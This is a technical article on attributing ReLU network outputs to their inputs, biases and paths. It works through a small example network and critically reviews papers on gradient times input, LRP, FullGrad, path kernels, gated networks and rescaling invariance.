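At the input layer, the backward product is J, and the contribution of each input is its value times its coefficient in J, a rule known as gradient times input. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, explain the multiplication with the example of two investments that grow to a total of 1.05 x1 + 10 x2, where x1 and x2 are the amounts invested. An extra dollar earns more in the second investment because its coefficient is larger. But if someone has put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first accounts for 105,000 dollars of the total and the second for only 10,000. They call the coefficients a local attribution and the products a global one.

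In this linear example, the product is also the amount by which the output falls when the input is set to zero. This may not hold when gates can switch. At A, the contribution of x2 is 2, the entire output. Setting x2 to zero moves the input to (2, 0), where v1 is closed and v2 has an activation of 3, so the output is still 2. The output is also 2 at the origin, which lies outside A's region.

Ancona and colleagues measured how closely contributions track such changes. For each of about a thousand examples per data set, they set randomly chosen groups of inputs to zero, with a hundred groups of each size, and correlated the change in the output with the group's summed contributions. They compared gradient times input with several related methods. On a shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods did almost perfectly because the network behaved almost linearly. On Inception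 V3, a deep image classifier, the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting even the sign of the change. They also proved that none of the methods can match the change for groups of every size unless the model behaves linearly, since one number per input can't represent interactions between inputs.

### The link to relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, looks quite different from a gradient. It treats the output score as "relevance" and passes it down one layer at a time. Each unit divides its relevance among the units below in proportion to the terms they add to its summed input. A variant called epsilon-LRP adds a small term, epsilon, to the summed input in the denominator to prevent division by numbers close to zero.

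Leaving out epsilon, the calculation at A runs as follows:

- The output is 2 · 1 + 1 · 1 - 1 = 2. Its relevance of 2 splits into 2 for v1, 1 for v2 and -1 for the output bias.
- The summed input of v1 is 3 - 2 = 1. Its relevance of 2 splits into 6 for u1 and -4 for u2.
- The summed input of v2 is -3 + 2 + 2 = 1. Its relevance of 1 splits into -3 for u1, 2 for u2 and 2 for the bias.

In total, u1 receives 3 and u2 receives -2, which are their contributions. One more step assigns 0 to x1, 2 to x2 and -1 to the bias of u2, which matches gradient times input.

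Ancona and colleagues prove by induction that this always happens in ReLU networks. The induction assumes that the relevance of every unit in a layer equals its activation a times its backward coefficient. A unit with summed input z passes a fraction wh/z of its relevance to a unit below, where h is the lower unit's activation and w is the weight between them. The ratio a/z is the upper unit's gate, so the lower unit receives h times the weight, the gate and the upper unit's coefficient. Summed over all the units above, this is h times the lower unit's own backward coefficient. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) contains an earlier proof and shows that the agreement extends to max-pooling, where both methods assign the whole contribution to the location of the maximum.

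The proof requires epsilon to be negligible. Otherwise, an open unit with summed input z passes on only z/(z + epsilon) of its relevance, so a barely open unit can lose much of it. Relevance must also start from the score before the softmax, because LRP would treat the softmax differently from a gradient.

The denominators must also include the biases. If we leave them out at A and divide all relevance among the inputs, x1 receives -4 and x2 receives 6. These shares still add up to 2, but they make x1 appear to work strongly against the output even though its coefficient is zero. As Armenta (2026) points out in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, when the biases are included, the total relevance of the inputs is exactly c less than the output. At A, c is zero. At B, the inputs receive 0 and 1.5, and the remaining 1 belongs to the biases.

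*Not Just a Black Box* states the result too broadly, for all piecewise-linear activations. The proof needs a/z to equal the slope, which is true only on pieces whose line passes through the origin, as in the ReLU and the leaky ReLU. The hard tanh, which cuts values off at -1 and 1, turns a sum of 2 into 1, so the ratio is 0.5 but the slope is 0. The sigmoid is 0.5 at zero, so the ratio grows without limit as the sum approaches zero, and Ancona and colleagues found that epsilon-LRP gave no meaningful attributions with it.

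### Bias terms and FullGrad

Attribution methods usually display the shares of the inputs and ignore c. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, propose keeping the bias terms and listing them one by one. They write the output as

f(x) = (gradient with respect to x) · x + (gradient with respect to b) · b,

where b contains every bias in the network. The layer-by-layer equation at the input gives the same result, since the derivative of the output with respect to a hidden unit's bias is its gate times its backward coefficient. Srinivas and Fleuret derive it another way. Multiplying the input and all the biases by the same positive number multiplies the output by that number. A function with this property always equals the sum of its arguments times their derivatives.

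At A, the bias of u2 contributes -1, the bias of v2 contributes +2 and the output bias contributes -1. These cancel to c = 0, so the formula y = 2 x2 has no constant term. The biases still affect the output at A, which would be 4 without them. At B, u2 is closed, so its bias contributes nothing and c = 1.

The constant thus depends on the input through the gates, even though the biases are fixed. This helps explain why the bias term alone correctly classified more than 30% of CIFAR-100 test images, a result reported in the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024). With 100 classes, a constant that was the same for every image could not do much better than 1%.

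Srinivas and Fleuret prove that, in general, no rule for folding the bias terms into a map with one number per input can satisfy both what they call weak dependence and completeness. Weak dependence means that the map is constant on each region and depends only on the region's coefficients and constant term. Completeness here means that the output can be recovered from the map and the input together, which is broader than requiring the map to sum to the output.

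Suppose a map has both properties and the network has d inputs. A region's formula has d + 1 numbers (d coefficients and the constant), but the map has only d, so two different formulas must give the same map. The output can be recovered from the map and the input, so both formulas must give the same output at every input in the region. But two affine functions that agree throughout an open region are identical, which contradicts the formulas being different.

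The counting step requires the map to vary continuously with the formula, which the paper doesn't state. Otherwise one could pack two real numbers into one by interleaving their digits. No practical method does this, so the result holds in practice. The theorem is qualified with "in general" because networks without biases are an exception. In these networks c is always zero, and J itself has both properties.

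The usual maps leave out the constant term c. In the small network, raising the output bias by 5 adds 5 to every output but leaves J at (0, 2) throughout A's region, so J and the input are not enough to recover the output. Gradient times input has the same problem and also varies within the region. Adding c is enough to recover the output. Armenta arranges the inputs' contributions in a matrix with one row per class and adds a column for c, so that each row sums to the class score. With one output, the matrix is (0, 2, 0) at A and (0, 1.5, 1) at B. The full gradient gives more detail than completeness requires, because it also shows which biases produced c.

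### Turning the bias terms into a heat map

There are too many bias terms to read in a list, so Srinivas and Fleuret also propose a heat map for convolutional networks, called FullGrad. A convolution applies the same bias at every position, so its bias terms form a small image. FullGrad takes the absolute values of each image, rescales them to between 0 and 1, enlarges the image to the size of the input and adds up all the images, along with a similarly processed map of gradient times input. These steps discard the signs and magnitudes that made the decomposition exact. FullGrad also omits the biases of fully connected layers, which have no position in the image. Srinivas and Fleuret call the map approximate, and by their theorem it can't have both properties.

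On ImageNet photographs, blacking out the pixels that FullGrad ranked lowest changed a VGG-16 network's score less than blacking out those ranked lowest by four other methods. On CIFAR-100, a network retrained after the highest-ranked pixels were removed from every image lost the most accuracy when the ranking came from FullGrad. The processing steps affected the results, though. A version that kept the signs did better at turning a handwritten 8 into a 3 by deleting pixels.

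Grabska-Barwińska doubted that the bias terms were responsible for these successes. Setting all biases to zero in more than 20 ImageNet classifiers ruined those with batch normalisation, whose stored constants act as biases. Five of the six without it lost less than 1% in accuracy. Grabska-Barwińska then gradually shrank the biases of VGG-16 and ResNet-50 to zero while retraining them. VGG-16 recovered its full performance and ResNet-50 more than 99% of it. In the bias-free ResNet-50, the contributions at every layer added up to the score for the gazelle, 20.2, as they must when there are no biases.

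However, the best heat maps from ResNet-50 did not improve. The test altered pixels from least to most important, as ranked by a map, until the predicted class changed, and compared the result with that for maps taken from other images. Signed maps from the bias-free network were more accurate than those from the original, but maps of absolute values hardly improved. In VGG-16, heat maps of unit contributions beat those of bias terms at every layer, and the sum of the maps from the top three layers alone beat a version of FullGrad. Grabska-Barwińska concludes that completeness isn't essential for interpretability and that FullGrad works because it combines many layers.

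That is convincing for heat maps, because the test only measures whether a map ranks the parts of an image correctly, and a ranking by absolute value does not use an exact sum. Someone who wants to know how much of a score comes from each source still needs the bias terms. In the original ResNet-50, leaving them out would give many layers a total with the wrong sign.

### Following each sensor through a network

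A backward pass explains one output at a time. For a network with thousands of outputs, such as one that marks vehicles on a map of a car's surroundings, working forward from the inputs takes less computation. Park, Park and colleagues (2025) do this in *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* to find out how much each sensor adds to such a map. Their network combines features from cameras with features from radar or LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light.

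The method takes two passes. The first runs the network normally and stores the ratio of output to input at every activation function, which for a ReLU is the gate. The second freezes these ratios and sends each sensor's features through the network as a separate stream, with another stream for the biases. The network is linear when the ratios are frozen, so the streams add up to the original activations at every layer and to the original map at the end.

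The table of shares at A is a small version of this, with x1 and x2 as the two sensors. In a network built only from ReLUs and affine layers, a sensor's share of an output is the sum of gradient times input over all the features from that sensor. Park and colleagues start at the layer where the sensors' features are first combined, so the inputs in this product are features that separate networks have extracted from the raw data. Their method can also freeze the variance in layer normalisation, in which case the frozen map no longer equals the Jacobian.

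In one of their examples, the radar share of the map marks a vehicle for which the camera share gives little evidence. They tested the method more systematically on 6,019 samples from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. They replaced one sensor's data with data from an unrelated moment and compared each sensor's share before and after. Only the replaced sensor's share should change. The table gives the correlations between the old and new shares.

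| Sensors and method | Share compared | After replacing radar or LiDAR | After replacing camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar and camera, nothing frozen | Radar | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| | Camera | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| Radar and camera, frozen | Radar | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| | Camera | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| LiDAR and camera, nothing frozen | LiDAR | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| | Camera | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| LiDAR and camera, frozen | LiDAR | 0.09 | 1.00 |
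| | Camera | 1.00 | 0.44 |

Park and colleagues take the correlations of 1.00 as evidence that the method separates the sensors. But they kept the ratios from the original data when they replaced a sensor. With everything frozen, the camera's share depends only on the camera's features, so it could not have changed. The values of 1.00 confirm that the software works and reveal nothing about how the sensors interact in the network. The comparison with the unfrozen network is also uneven, because that network was free to respond to the new data. (The mean squared errors reported for the unfrozen and partly frozen networks are identical for radar and LiDAR in all twelve cases, which looks like a copying error.)

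A real test would have recomputed the gates. In the small network, changing x1 from 2 to -0.5 moves input A into B's region, and x2's share falls from 2 to 1 even though x2 is unchanged. So one sensor can change another's share by switching gates, and a decomposition with frozen gates doesn't show this.

The same effect explains why the map produced by the bias stream shows some of the vehicles, even though that stream carries no signal from any sensor. Park and colleagues attribute this to the frozen activation functions, which shape the constants in a pattern set by the real sensor data. Sensor information therefore also reaches the output through the gates, and the method assigns it to the biases.

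One could instead divide the bias stream among the sensors, but their shares would then depend on the rule used to divide it. Park and colleagues tried splitting the batch-normalisation constants equally among the streams. After a change of radar data, the correlation between the old and new radar shares was 0.50, compared with 0.15 when the constants stayed in the bias stream. The mean squared error was 9.58 in both cases. We would expect this if the equal split adds the same constant to the radar share before and after the change, which makes the two shares more alike without affecting the difference between them. Under either rule, the shares add up to the network's output.

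## The output as a sum over paths

The product J = W3 D2 W2 D1 W1 is a compact way of writing a sum. Each entry of a matrix product adds up products of entries, one from each matrix. Here, each of those products follows one path through the network, from an input through one unit in each hidden layer to the output. Multiplying out the whole formula gives

y = sum over all paths of (starting signal · path value · path gate)

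The starting signal is the value of the input where the path begins. The path value is the product of the weights along the path. The path gate is the product of the gates on the path, so it is 1 if every unit on the path is open and 0 otherwise. *GLAI* (Mestre, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) proves the formula by writing out the gated matrix product entry by entry.

The small network has eight paths that start at inputs. At A = (2, 1) every gate is open, so all eight contribute.

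| Units on the path | Value from x1 | Contribution from x1 | Value from x2 | Contribution from x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u1, v1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| u1, v2 | -1 | -2 | -1 | -1 |
| u2, v1 | -2 | -4 | 2 | 2 |
| u2, v2 | 1 | 2 | -1 | -1 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The path values add up to the Jacobian, (0, 2), and the contributions add up to gradient times input. The four contributions from x1 are sizeable but cancel to zero. Over both inputs, the positive contributions total 10 and the negative ones total -8, so the output is 2.

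The sum over paths can also include biases. *Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks* (Gagneux, Massias and colleagues, 2025) treats each bias as the start of a shorter path, whose starting signal is 1 and whose value includes the bias as an extra factor. At A, the bias of u2 contributes -2 through v1 and +1 through v2, the bias of v2 contributes +2, and the output bias contributes -1. These add up to c = 0. Mestre and colleagues instead add a unit with the constant value 1 to each layer, which turns the biases into ordinary weights.

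Path values are the same for every input, and only the starting signals and gates change. At B = (0, 1.5), u2 is closed, which removes four of the eight input paths. The two remaining paths from x2 contribute 3 and -1.5, and the two from x1 contribute nothing because x1 is zero. The biases of v2 and the output add 2 - 1 = 1, so the total is 2.5, as before.

### The number of paths

A network with d inputs and L hidden layers of m units has d · m^L input paths to each output. The small network has 2 · 2^2 = 8. A network with 784 inputs and four hidden layers of 128 units, a modest size for classifying handwritten digits, has about 210 billion paths to each class score but only about 150,000 weights. Each additional layer of the same width multiplies the number of paths by 128.

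A forward pass computes this sum without listing its terms because all paths that meet at a unit can continue in the same ways. By the distributive law, the network can add up everything that arrives at a unit and then multiply the total by each outgoing weight. In the small network, multiplying out the eight paths one at a time takes 24 multiplications, while going layer by layer takes 10.

The same shortcut works for other sums over all paths. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2023) study path-norms in *A Path-Norm Toolkit for Modern Networks*. Path-norms measure the overall size of a network's path values and, like those values, don't change when a unit's incoming weights and bias are doubled and its outgoing weights halved. Replacing every weight with its absolute value and feeding in an input of all ones gives the sum of the absolute path values. In the small network without its biases,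 this gives (2, 2) in the first layer, (4, 4) in the second and 12 at the output, which is the sum of the eight absolute values in the table. Gonon and colleagues show that the calculation fails for networks with max-pooling unless one first replaces the maximum with a sum. The calculation gives only the total, so finding the strongest individual paths requires a search.

### Splitting paths at a unit

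Any path from the input to a hidden unit can be combined with any path from that unit to the output. The sum over all paths through the unit is therefore the sum over the parts before it, times the unit's gate, times the sum over the parts after it. Gagneux and colleagues express this product using one subnetwork that ends at the unit and another that starts there.

At A, the parts of the paths before u1 have the values 2 (from x1), 1 (from x2) and 0 (from the bias), which add up to u1's activation, 3. The parts after u1 have the values 2 (through v1) and -1 (through v2), which add up to its backward coefficient, 1. Multiplying the activation by the coefficient gives u1's contribution, 3. So the forward product adds up the first parts of the paths, the backward product adds up the second parts, and a unit's contribution is the total for all paths through it.

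Splitting the paths also gives the change in the Jacobian when a single gate switches, because the switch adds or removes exactly the paths through that unit. Moving from B's region to A's opens u2 and changes J from (1, 1) to (0, 2). The change, (-1, 1), is u2's backward coefficient, -1, times its row of W1, (1, -1).

Gagneux and colleagues use this to determine which networks compute convex functions, whose slope never decreases along a straight line. Wherever a single unit switches on or off, its backward coefficient must not be negative, or the slope would decrease as the unit turns on. The small network fails this test at u2. The usual way to guarantee convexity is to forbid negative weights after the first layer, so that the part of any path after a unit has a non-negative value.

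This requirement is stricter than necessary for convexity. Gagneux and colleagues give an example with two hidden layers of two units that computes a convex function even though one of the weights required to be nonnegative is negative. The two path segments from the first unit to the output have values -1 and 2. Wherever that unit switches, the negative segment is open only if the positive one is also open, so the sum over open segments is never negative. They prove that no network of the same size that meets the requirement can compute this function, even with extra connections from the inputs to later layers. The sign of a single weight doesn't determine whether a network is convex, because the condition for convexity applies to a sum over paths.

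### Path features and the path kernel

Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, use the path sum to separate the role of the gates from that of the weights. For a network without biases, they multiply each path's starting signal by its path gate and collect the products into an input-dependent vector called the neural path feature. The path values, which do not depend on the input, form a second vector of the same length, and the output is the inner product of the two.

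The neural path kernel measures the similarity of two inputs by the inner product of their path features. A path adds to it only if it is open for both inputs, in which case it adds the product of its two starting signals. In a fully connected network, every input coordinate feeds every unit in the first layer, so the same number of shared open paths starts from each coordinate. The kernel is therefore

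K(x, x') = (inner product of x and x') · (number of shared open paths per input coordinate).

For a whole data set, the kernel matrix is the Gram matrix of the inputs, which contains all their pairwise inner products, multiplied entry by entry by a matrix of shared path counts. The inner product of A and B is 2 · 0 + 1 · 1.5 = 1.5. Both inputs have u1, v1 and v2 open, so they share two open paths per coordinate, and the kernel is 2 · 1.5 = 3 (leaving out the bias paths).

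The neural tangent kernel describes how gradient descent trains the weights of a very wide network whose gates stay fixed. It is the inner product of the gradients of the output with respect to the weights at two inputs, and it determines how much a small training step on one input changes the output at the other. Expanding this inner product gives a sum over pairs of paths.

Suppose each weight starts at +σ or -σ with equal probability, independently of the gates. Two different paths that share a weight always differ in some other weight, whose random sign makes the pair's term zero on average. Only the pairing of each path with itself remains. A path with k weights contributes k · σ^(2(k-1)) times the product of its two path features, since the derivative with respect to each weight is the product of the other k - 1. Lakshminarayanan and Singh prove that, as the width grows to infinity,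 the tangent kernel converges to k · σ^(2(k-1)) times the path kernel. In this setting, what the network can learn depends only on the inputs and the open paths they share.

In an ordinary ReLU network, the same weights set the gates, so the assumption of independence fails. The gates also change during training. The theorem therefore describes an idealised learner, and only experiments can show how much the changing gates matter.

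### Testing the gates separately

For their experiments, Lakshminarayanan and Singh built deep gated networks, which consist of two networks with the same architecture. The first computes gates from the input in the usual way. The second has its own weights and multiplies each unit's summed input by the corresponding gate from the first. The second network's output is still a sum over paths, but its weights determine only the path values, while the first network's weights determine the path gates.

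The experiments compared several ways of obtaining the gates. Random gates come from an untrained network that stays fixed. Fixed learnt gates come from a fully trained ReLU network, while the second network starts from new random weights. In a third version, both networks train together. This version uses smooth gates because a gate that is only 0 or 1 has no useful gradient. The networks for MNIST, a data set of digits, were fully connected. Those for CIFAR-10, a data set of small photographs in ten classes, had four convolutional layers, with or without global pooling, which averages each feature over the whole image.

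| Data and network | Training method | Random gates | Trained together | Fixed learnt gates | ReLU network | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | SGD | 95.85 | 97.86 | 97.10 | 97.85 | 63% |
| MNIST | Adam | 96.02 | 98.22 | 97.82 | 98.14 | 85% |
| CIFAR-10, no pooling | SGD | 58.92 | 63.21 | 63.06 | 67.02 | 51% |
| CIFAR-10, no pooling | Adam | 64.86 | 69.45 | 71.40 | 72.43 | 86% |
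| CIFAR-10, pooling | SGD | 67.36 | 74.57 | 78.52 | 78.90 | 97% |
| CIFAR-10, pooling | Adam | 67.09 | 77.12 | 79.68 | 80.32 | 95% |

The middle columns give test accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. The last column, calculated from these averages, gives the share of the accuracy gap between random gates and the ReLU network that fixed learnt gates close. SGD and Adam are two variants of gradient descent. The random gates in the table are independent of the second network's starting weights. Using the same starting weights for both networks, as in a ReLU network, changed the accuracy by at most 0.5 points, so the theorem's independence assumption seems to matter little here.

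Lakshminarayanan and Singh conclude that almost all the information a ReLU network learns is stored in its gates. The two rows with pooling are consistent with this, but "almost all" is too strong in general, because between 14% and 49% of the gap remains with fixed learnt gates in the other four rows.

The conclusion is also broader than what the experiment measures. With random gates, training the weights alone reaches 67% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, and about 96% on MNIST, so most of the accuracy doesn't require learnt gates. The networks with fixed learnt gates also had all their path values retrained on the labelled data. Without that step, their outputs would have been random. None of the experiments kept the learnt path values and retrained the gates from scratch, so they don't show whether the gates or the path values are harder to replace.

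Gates and weights don't store information separately, because the weights leading up to a unit determine when its gate opens. Keeping the learnt gates therefore means keeping nearly all of the trained network's weights and running that network on every new image. The experiments do show that learnt gates are useful to a second network with new weights, and that random gates are clearly worse. This is a reason for caution when interpreting path contributions, because two networks with identical gates and similar accuracy can have quite different path values.

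Lakshminarayanan and Singh contrast their result with earlier work by Fiat, Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, who tested the opposite hypothesis, that ReLU networks owe their success mainly to training the weights. They found that ordinary networks with one hidden layer were only marginally better than equally shallow networks with random gates on MNIST and a similar data set of clothing images. The two results are compatible, because in the table random gates are only about two points behind on MNIST but much further behind in deeper networks on photographs.

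The tangent kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network reaches 77.43% accuracy on CIFAR-10, between the results for random and learnt gates. Lakshminarayanan and Singh infer that finite networks outperform the kernel because the networks learn their gates. They took gates from a ReLU network after every 10 epochs (passes through the training data) and trained new weights for each set. Accuracy rose steadily from 72% with gates from epoch 10 to 79.43% with gates from epoch 60. This trend supports their explanation, but the kernel's score comes from earlier work in which the finite network reached 83.30%, so the comparison is probably between different architectures.

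### Changing the order of the layers

Counting shared open paths doesn't require listing them either. A shared path goes through one unit per layer, each open for both inputs. Any combination of such units forms a path, so the count is the product of the number of shared open units in each layer. For A and B it is 1 · 2 = 2. In *Disentangling Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units Using Duality*, Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2021) conclude from this that the order of the layers shouldn't matter, because it doesn't affect the product. They also conclude that replacing the second network's input with a constant vector of ones should do little harm, because this removes the inner product of the inputs from the kernel but leaves the path counts unchanged.

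They tested both predictions on CIFAR-10 using gated networks with four convolutional layers, and tried all 24 orders in which the second network could receive the four sets of gates. Neither the order nor the constant input made a significant difference to accuracy. They argue that the second network learns path by path, because it can't build features from the image layer by layer if it never receives the image.

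Each network was trained with its gates already in the new order, so the result doesn't mean that one could shuffle the layers of a trained network. If the gates come from a ReLU network, that network still processes the image layer by layer. To rule this out, Lakshminarayanan and Singh also used a deep linearly gated network, in which the network that computes the gates has no ReLUs, so each gate depends on the sign of a linear function of the input.

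They also extend the path kernel to residual networks, whose skip connections let paths bypass blocks of layers. With b such connections, including or bypassing each block gives 2^b networks, and the kernel is a weighted sum of their path kernels. They suggest that this explains an earlier finding that removing one layer does little damage to a trained residual network but ruins a VGG network. The explanation is plausible, but the theorem is about infinitely wide networks with fixed gates. In a trained network, removing a layer also changes the inputs to later units and can switch their gates.

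### Where a path is open

*Half-Space Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yadav, Ramaswamy and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) describes a ReLU network as a mixture of very simple experts. Each expert is a path, a sequence of hidden units that computes a linear function of the input, and the gates determine which experts contribute to the output. The paper proposes studying the set of inputs for which a given path is open, rather than the network's linear regions, because there are far fewer paths than conceivable activation patterns.

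In a ReLU network, such a set need not be convex. The path through u1 and v2 is open at A = (2, 1) and at (-1, 2.5), but closed halfway between them, at (0.5, 1.75), because the boundary of v2 bends. Yadav and colleagues give an example in which the set consists of two separate intervals. In a deep linearly gated network, the set is always convex, because each gate is open on one side of a hyperplane, so a path through L hidden units is open on an intersection of L half-spaces.

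They trained small convolutional networks of each kind on CIFAR-10. The version with constant input feeds the second network a vector of ones.

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 96.3 | 72.17 |
| Linearly gated | 85.3 | 73.2 |
| Linearly gated, constant input | 84.9 | 72.2 |
| Linear, no gates | 42.3 | 40.79 |

Linearly gated networks match ReLU networks in this small experiment but fall behind in larger architectures. With 110-layer residual networks, they reached 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 94% for ReLU networks, and 67% against 73% on CIFAR-100. Lakshminarayanan and Singh reported in 2021 that linearly gated versions of two large networks kept at least 83.5% of the original accuracy, so they could have lost up to 16.5% of it. Yadav and colleagues regard the new networks as a faithful surrogate for ReLU networks. The small experiment supports this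 better than the large ones do, but similar accuracy wouldn't by itself prove that the two kinds of network compute their answers the same way.

The version with constant input is an extreme case for attribution. Its path values and starting signals are the same for every image, so its output can change only when a gate switches. Within each region the output is constant and the Jacobian is zero. Gradient times input therefore assigns zero to every pixel, even though the network's predictions depend on the image and are about as accurate as the ReLU network's.

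To see how gates develop during training, Yadav and colleagues trained networks with 16 units per layer on points around a circle. The target varied slowly along the top half and rapidly along the bottom half. Early in training, many more paths were open for points in the top half than in the bottom half, and this remained true until the end. A linearly gated network with fixed random gates took more than 2,000 epochs to fit the data, instead of about 200.

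They found the same bias toward simple regions in clothing images after scrambling the labels of half the classes. They suggest that gradient descent uses more paths than necessary on the easier part of a task. The experiments show where the open paths are, but not that moving paths to the harder part would improve the network.

### Training one weight per path

GLAI (GreenLightningAI) uses the path sum to speed up training. Mestre and colleagues train a small ReLU network for a limited number of epochs, freeze its gates, and then give each path its own weight. In an ordinary network, path values depend on each other because paths share weights. In the small network, for example, a path through u1 and v1 always has -2 times the value of the path through u1 and v2 from the same input. GLAI removes these constraints, so the eight path values become eight free parameters. With the gates frozen,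 the output is linear in these parameters, and training resembles linear or logistic regression on the path features.

Since the number of paths grows exponentially with depth, Mestre and colleagues keep only the strongest paths, so that the gating network and the path weights together have as many parameters as the network they replace. In their example, they start with a network of 1,280 inputs, 640 hidden units and 128 outputs, and halve the hidden layer to 320 units. They calculate that the smaller network has 225,000 parameters and 13 million paths, and that they can keep 5.2% of the paths. But a network with 320 hidden units actually has about 451,000 parameters and 52 million paths, so they could keep less than 1%.

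They tested GLAI on six tasks as a replacement for the "head", a small network on top of a large pretrained network whose weights stay fixed. Each original head had one hidden layer. The table compares the results for these heads, GLAI and a purely linear head, averaged over three runs. A speed-up above 1 means training was faster than with the original head.

| Task | Original head | GLAI | Linear head | Speed-up, GLAI | Speed-up, linear |
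|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet photographs, accuracy | 88.05% | 90.75% | 90.57% | 2.54 | 1.32 |
| Encyclopedia topics, accuracy | 97.70% | 97.89% | 95.44% | 3.50 | 2.68 |
| Unlabelled photographs, loss | 0.000163 | 0.000170 | 0.000300 | 1.05 | 0.81 |
| Unlabelled text, loss | 0.209 | 0.159 | 0.181 | 1.56 | 2.30 |
| Handwritten characters, few examples, accuracy | 90.00% | 96.67% | 95.33% | 1.85 | 1.07 |
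| News topics, few examples, accuracy | 52.50% | 48.33% | 51.67% | 0.92 | 1.39 |

The average speed-up was 1.92. Over all 18 pairs of runs, GLAI was significantly faster than the original heads (p = 0.007) and gave better results (p = 0.028). Against the linear heads, neither difference was significant at the 0.05 level (p = 0.065 for time and 0.056 for results). On the pet photographs, the linear head was nearly as accurate as GLAI, so the frozen gates added little to what the pretrained network already provided. They helped more on encyclopedia topics, where GLAI was more than two points ahead.

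Part of the speed-up may have nothing to do with paths. Mestre and colleagues trained GLAI's path weights with Adam and the original heads with SGD, and used different amounts of regularisation. They justify this by saying that the two training problems have different shapes, but without a run of the original heads with Adam, we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the optimiser.

GLAI also relies on the gates settling long before the weights do. Mestre and colleagues measured how much the set of examples that open each path changes from one epoch to the next, and found that it stabilised before the weights. The CIFAR-10 experiment of Lakshminarayanan and Singh suggests otherwise, since gates from later epochs kept giving better results up to epoch 60. The difference may be due to the task, because a head on a fixed pretrained network receives features that are already useful, whereas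 a network trained on raw images has to learn them through its own gates. Mestre and colleagues limit their claims to shallow heads and leave deeper networks, including transformers, to future work.

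## What the decompositions determine and what changes them

Many different sets of weights compute the same function, but most of the quantities in the earlier sections can differ between them, so an explanation of one network may not hold for another with the same outputs. Activations change most easily. Path values are harder to change, and the local affine map stays the same as long as the function does.

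### Rescaling, reordering and splitting units

Multiplying the incoming weights and bias of u1 in the small network by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the function unchanged, because ReLU(10z) = 10 · ReLU(z). At A, the activation of u1 rises from 3 to 30 and its backward coefficient falls from 1 to 0.1, so its contribution is still 3. The path values don't change either, because every path through u1 uses one incoming and one outgoing weight. The same holds for any positive factor, but a negative factor would make the unit active on the wrong side of its boundary.

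Swapping u1 and u2 along with their weights also preserves the function. It reorders the activations, contributions and path values without changing any of the numbers.

Splitting a unit has a larger effect. If we replace u1 with two copies that have the same incoming weights and give each copy half of the outgoing weights, each copy has an activation of 3 but contributes only 1.5, and each path through u1 becomes two paths with half the value. If one copy instead gets the original outgoing weights times 2 and the other gets them times -1, the function is still the same, but the copies contribute 6 and -3. So the size and even the sign of a unit's contribution depend on how one writes the network.

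| | Rescaling a unit | Reordering units | Splitting a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Change | Change order | Repeat |
| Contributions of units | Same | Change order | Divide between the copies |
| Path values | Same | Change order | Divide between the copies |
| Local affine map | Same | Same | Same |

Networks of the same size that compute the same function can also have different path values. Armenta gives an example with one input and two hidden units, where one network computes ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(x) and the other computes 1.5 ReLU(x) + 1.5 ReLU(x). Both equal 3 ReLU(x), but no rescaling or reordering turns one set of path values into the other.

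Two networks that compute the same function near an input have the same local affine map there, with the same J and c, whatever their architectures, provided the input is regular in both. This can fail if the input is not regular. For example, the network ReLU(x - 1) - ReLU(1 - x) + 1 equals x everywhere, but at x = 1 both of its units are at their switching points. If both gates are treated as closed, the matrix product gives a coefficient of 0 and a constant of 1, instead of 1 and 0.

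Activations also don't determine the local function. If the summed input of u1 changes from x1 + x2 to 2 x1 + 2 x2 - 3, every activation and the output stay the same at A, because both expressions equal 3 there, but the local formula changes from 2 x2 to x1 + 3 x2 - 3. Armenta proves that such changes are possible under mild conditions. In a convolutional network, where one can't alter the first-layer weights one position at a time, a change to the output layer has the same effect.

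Armenta tested how rescaling affects standard comparisons of activations in three pretrained image classifiers, ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet. Armenta scaled each unit by a random factor between 0 and 2 and compensated for it in the next layer. This was done with 50 sets of factors per network, and the activations of the last hidden layer were compared before and after rescaling on 25,000 ImageNet photographs. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular similarity score that is 1 for a perfect match, averaged between 0.90 and 0.94. None of the seven measures of activations that returned a value gave a perfect match, although each rescaled network computed exactly the same function as the original.

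This follows from the definitions of the measures, none of which is invariant to rescaling each unit by its own factor. Armenta points out that canonical correlation analysis, which the study left out, is invariant to such rescaling. The effect on CKA is also moderate compared with the scores of 0.36 to 0.54 between different architectures. Anyone comparing activations should choose a measure that is invariant to rescaling, but the CKA score between a network and its rescaled copy is still much higher than the score between two different networks.

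### Path-lifting and path-norms

Path-lifting collects the values of all paths, including those that start at biases, in a single vector Φ. The small network has eight input paths and seven bias paths, so its Φ has 15 entries. As with neural path features, the output is the inner product of Φ with a vector that holds the starting signal for each open path and zero for each closed path.

As long as no gate switches, the output is linear in Φ, even though it is a complicated polynomial in the weights. Stock and Gribonval (2021), in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability*, use this linearity, together with invariance to rescaling, to study networks of any depth. Gonon and colleagues extended path-lifting to skip connections and max-pooling, but their extension doesn't cover attention.

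Path-lifting can be used to bound how steep a network's function is. Each entry of the Jacobian is a sum of open path values, so it can't exceed the sum of their absolute values. If no input changes by more than some amount, the output changes by at most that amount times the path-norm. Counting only the paths from inputs, the small network's path-norm is 12. The true maximum is 4, which occurs in the region where the network computes 4 x2 - 3.

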